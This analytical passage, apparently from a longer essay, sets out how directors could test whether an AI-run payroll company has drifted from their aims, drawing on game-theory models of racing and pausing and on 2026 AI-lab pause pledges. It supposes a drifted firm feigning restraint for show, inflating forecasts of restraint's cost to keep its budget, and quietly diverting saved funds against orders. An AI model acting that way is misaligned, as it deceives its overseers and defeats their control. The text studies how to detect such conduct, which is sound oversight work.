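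Under Kydd's condition, the payroll company's good behaviour is evidence that it hasn't drifted only if a drifted firm would lose too much by behaving the same way. The directors could watch whether the company's self-investment share falls when rivals ease off, whether it accepts a verified limit that also binds its rivals, and whether it tells the directors what it would lose through restraint and leaves the choice to them.

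### When rivals ease off

If competitors force the company to spend 80% on its own AI, the share should fall when that pressure eases. Suppose both competitors accept a cap of 50% and an outside auditor confirms that they are keeping to it. The directors put the chance of drift at 10.5%, their estimate after seeing a high share in a market with heavy rivalry. Suppose also that a drifted firm would keep its share high after the cap with probability 0.8, and a faithful firm with probability 0.2, perhaps because it has signed long contracts for computing power or doubts that the cap will last. If the share stays high, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the chance of drift rises to about 32%.

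In the earlier market of a thousand firms, 95 drifted firms and 810 faithful ones showed a high share. After the cap, 76 of those drifted firms and 162 of the faithful ones still do, so drifted firms make up 76 of the 238 firms that still show a high share.

A drifted firm that knows the directors are watching may cut its spending for show. If half of the drifted firms that would have kept spending do this, only 38 still have a high share, and the evidence becomes much weaker.

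| | Chance of drift if the share stays high | Chance of drift if the share falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drifted firm cuts spending for show | 32% | 2.8% |
| Half of those that would have kept spending do | 19% | 8.1% |

Pretence weakens the reassuring result most. A fall in the share cuts the estimate by almost three quarters if pretence is ruled out, but by less than a quarter if it is allowed for. By Kydd's reasoning, the directors can make pretence a greater sacrifice by watching for longer. A patient drifted firm would lose very little by keeping its spending low for three months, but if it did so for three years it might lose the future it wanted. Unexpected events also help, such as a competitor losing a lawsuit or delaying its next model by six months, because the firm would have less time to stage a response.

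Some competition would remain even if a developer's competitors all agreed to stop improving their products. The developer would keep losing buyers to free open-weight models, as the market data showed, and so would have a reason to keep spending. A rival's departure is also a poor substitute for a cap, because it can give a firm more reason to spend. In the simulation of the processor industry, Intel spent more on research without AMD because it could charge more for each improvement. A payroll company that raised its spending after a competitor went bankrupt might only be responding to the same incentive.

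### A limit that binds the rivals too

The competitive-pressure explanation implies that the company would spend less if its rivals had to do the same. The directors can check this by offering to negotiate a spending limit that also binds rivals, which a firm that wants growth for its own sake would resist.

But a faithful firm might have good reasons to refuse the limit. Its owners may expect to win the race, or a fourth company may stay outside the agreement. A drifted firm might accept if the limit were loose or if the firm were already ahead, since a freeze would protect its lead. This test also overlaps with the previous one, because a firm that refuses a limit will usually keep its share high, so the directors should not multiply the two likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

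Whether a faithful firm would keep to a limit depends partly on how dangerous the race is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from not at all to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. For payroll companies, this might be an AI failure so bad that governments ban automated payroll.

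Let *α* be the rate at which a year of a firm's own full-speed development raises its profit, *β* the rate at which a year of its rival's development lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the yearly risk is constant once the firms have gone past the safe level, two cutoffs decide what they do:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)*α*

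Suppose *α* is 60%, *β* is 40% and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs for the risk are 10% and 30% a year. If the risk is below 10%, each firm does better by racing, so even faithful firms would break an agreement to slow down. Between 10% and 30%, either a race or a joint slowdown can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 30%, a firm at the safe level would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did, so it could not blame its rival if it raced.

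The middle range is the most relevant to the payroll company's excuse. Suppose the risk is 20% and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. A permanent joint slowdown is then worth five years of current profit to each firm, while a race is worth only 3.3. But neither firm can get the better result by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival ends up about 1.5% worse off if it slows down while the rival keeps racing than if it races too. In this range, a firm's refusal to slow down would therefore be a sign of drift if its rival agreed to slow down too, but not otherwise.

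This assumes the firms can check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models in secret and reveal them only after a delay. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival finds out, and the lead grows with the delay. The table uses the same figures to give the longest delay at which a joint slowdown still holds.

| Yearly risk during a race | Longest delay before cheating comes to light |
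| --- | --- |
| 10% | None |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 34 months |

At a risk of 12%, a faithful firm could agree to a limit if it would learn of cheating within six months, but would have reason to refuse if detection took a year. The directors should therefore find out how quickly cheating could be detected before they count a refusal against the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside each firm to shorten the delay. The company's response to that proposal would also be informative, because a firm that wanted only to keep up with its rivals should welcome inspectors who report on every firm.

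The directors could spoil the test by offering too large a reward. In a model of relations between states, *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows that when states reliably reward cooperation, hostile states have a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of their intentions. If the directors promised a bigger budget and less supervision to any firm that agreed to the cap, a drifted firm would gladly agree.

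### Waiting for the other to stop

Many proposals for a pause fail because the parties can't settle who stops first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once and for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of developing further outweighs the profit, even if its rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and will want to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the race can continue forever, because the first firm to stop loses ground until its rival notices.

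They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a "crazy" type that never stops. A drifted firm that wants growth for its own sake would behave the same way. In their numerical example, if we measure time in years, disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all.

| Average time before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two willing firms can do |
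| --- | --- |
| Three years | Stop together on an agreed date, or race for ever |
| One year | Only race for ever |
| Six months | One can stop first and expect the other to follow, though a race remains possible |

If two firms can learn a little sooner whether the other has stopped, an agreement to stop that they would otherwise have kept can fail. Each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so both keep going. Stopping first becomes worth the risk only when the news arrives faster still.

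The payroll company might therefore well say "we will stop when we see them stop" even if it is faithful, but what it does once it has proof that its rival has stopped is much more revealing. In this model, a firm that cares about profit stops as soon as it learns that its rival has, while a firm bent on growth carries on. A real pause is usually temporary, though, and Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on the race no longer holds if firms can start again. The risk might also persist after everyone has stopped. Even a faithful firm would then have no reason to stop in response to a severe but steady danger, because stopping would not reduce it.

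### Telling the principals what restraint would cost

A 1903 British army memo compared what would happen if only Britain, only Russia, or both countries built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It concluded that Britain should build but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

The payroll company's reply to its board also omits options. It compares spending 80% only with losing the customers, and leaves out approaching the competitors, selling the business or settling for a smaller share of the market. A faithful firm could make this mistake, but it should readily supply the missing options if the directors ask.

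A drifted firm might make every cheaper option look ruinous, because answering honestly could lose it part of its budget. The directors can test its estimates by sometimes choosing the cheaper option. Suppose the firm forecasts that cutting its self-investment share from 80% to 60% would lose it 10% of its customers within six months. The directors could order the cut for one product, such as payroll for restaurants, and wait six months. If only 2% of the restaurants leave, the forecast was wrong. If the directors find the saved money in another part of the AI budget, the firm has disobeyed them.

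Jervis similarly advises states that distrust each other to split one large deal into a series of small ones and check at each step whether the other side has kept its word. But Kydd's condition sets a minimum size for the steps. A drifted company might give up some restaurants to keep control of everything else, so obedience in a small trial is weak evidence that it hasn't drifted.

A single bad forecast also proves little, since faithful managers can misjudge their market, as General Motors did. A run of forecasts that all exaggerated the cost of restraint would be more suspicious, because honest mistakes should sometimes understate it. None of these checks works for directors who approve only a yearly market-share target, because they have already given up the choice that the company was supposed to offer them.

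### Pauses and promises in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are human-run companies, and nobody has shown that either has drifted from its principals' aims. Their recent decisions illustrate how hard such behaviour is to interpret.

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train a new model without first making certain that its safeguards were good enough. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in February and committed instead to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Its chief science officer explained that stopping alone would help nobody. On an innocent reading, Anthropic was in the middle range of the slowdown model, where a firm gains nothing by holding back alone. A less innocent reading is that the company kept the promise while it required no sacrifice and withdrew it when it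 threatened to require one. Either way, the episode shows why an overseer should give little credit for a promise that has not yet required a sacrifice.

A faithful firm under pressure might answer an offer of a joint limit in the terms Anthropic used in June. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in front, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also listed what an agreement would need to settle, including what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge.

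Anthropic also gave up nothing by making the offer, because the means to verify a pause did not exist at the time. Nolan notes that the offer came a week after the company confidentially filed to go public, and within about a month of its overtaking OpenAI as the most valuable AI company. The leading firm has the least to lose from a freeze. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using regulation to slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies.

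Other leaders have said similar things. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said he thought so. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined Hassabis in supporting a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safety research could catch up. Because all the rivals make this offer, it can't be used to tell them apart. Admitting outside evaluators is a better signal, because a company has to accept the intrusion before any agreement exists. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

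OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

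The second pause lasted eleven days. The formula for how fast buyers leave an ageing model implies that a leading developer that made no progress for that long would lose about 6% of its market share. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it probably lost less. Competition had evidently left it some slack, and on the innocent reading its managers used that slack for safety. But a company whose model has just reached the internet has other reasons to stop, including bad publicity and the prospect of new laws. A drifted AI-run firm would also want to contain a new model that did not share its aims. The pauses are therefore better evidence about the market than about OpenAI's motives. They make it harder for a leading developer to claim that competition prevents it from stopping for a fortnight.
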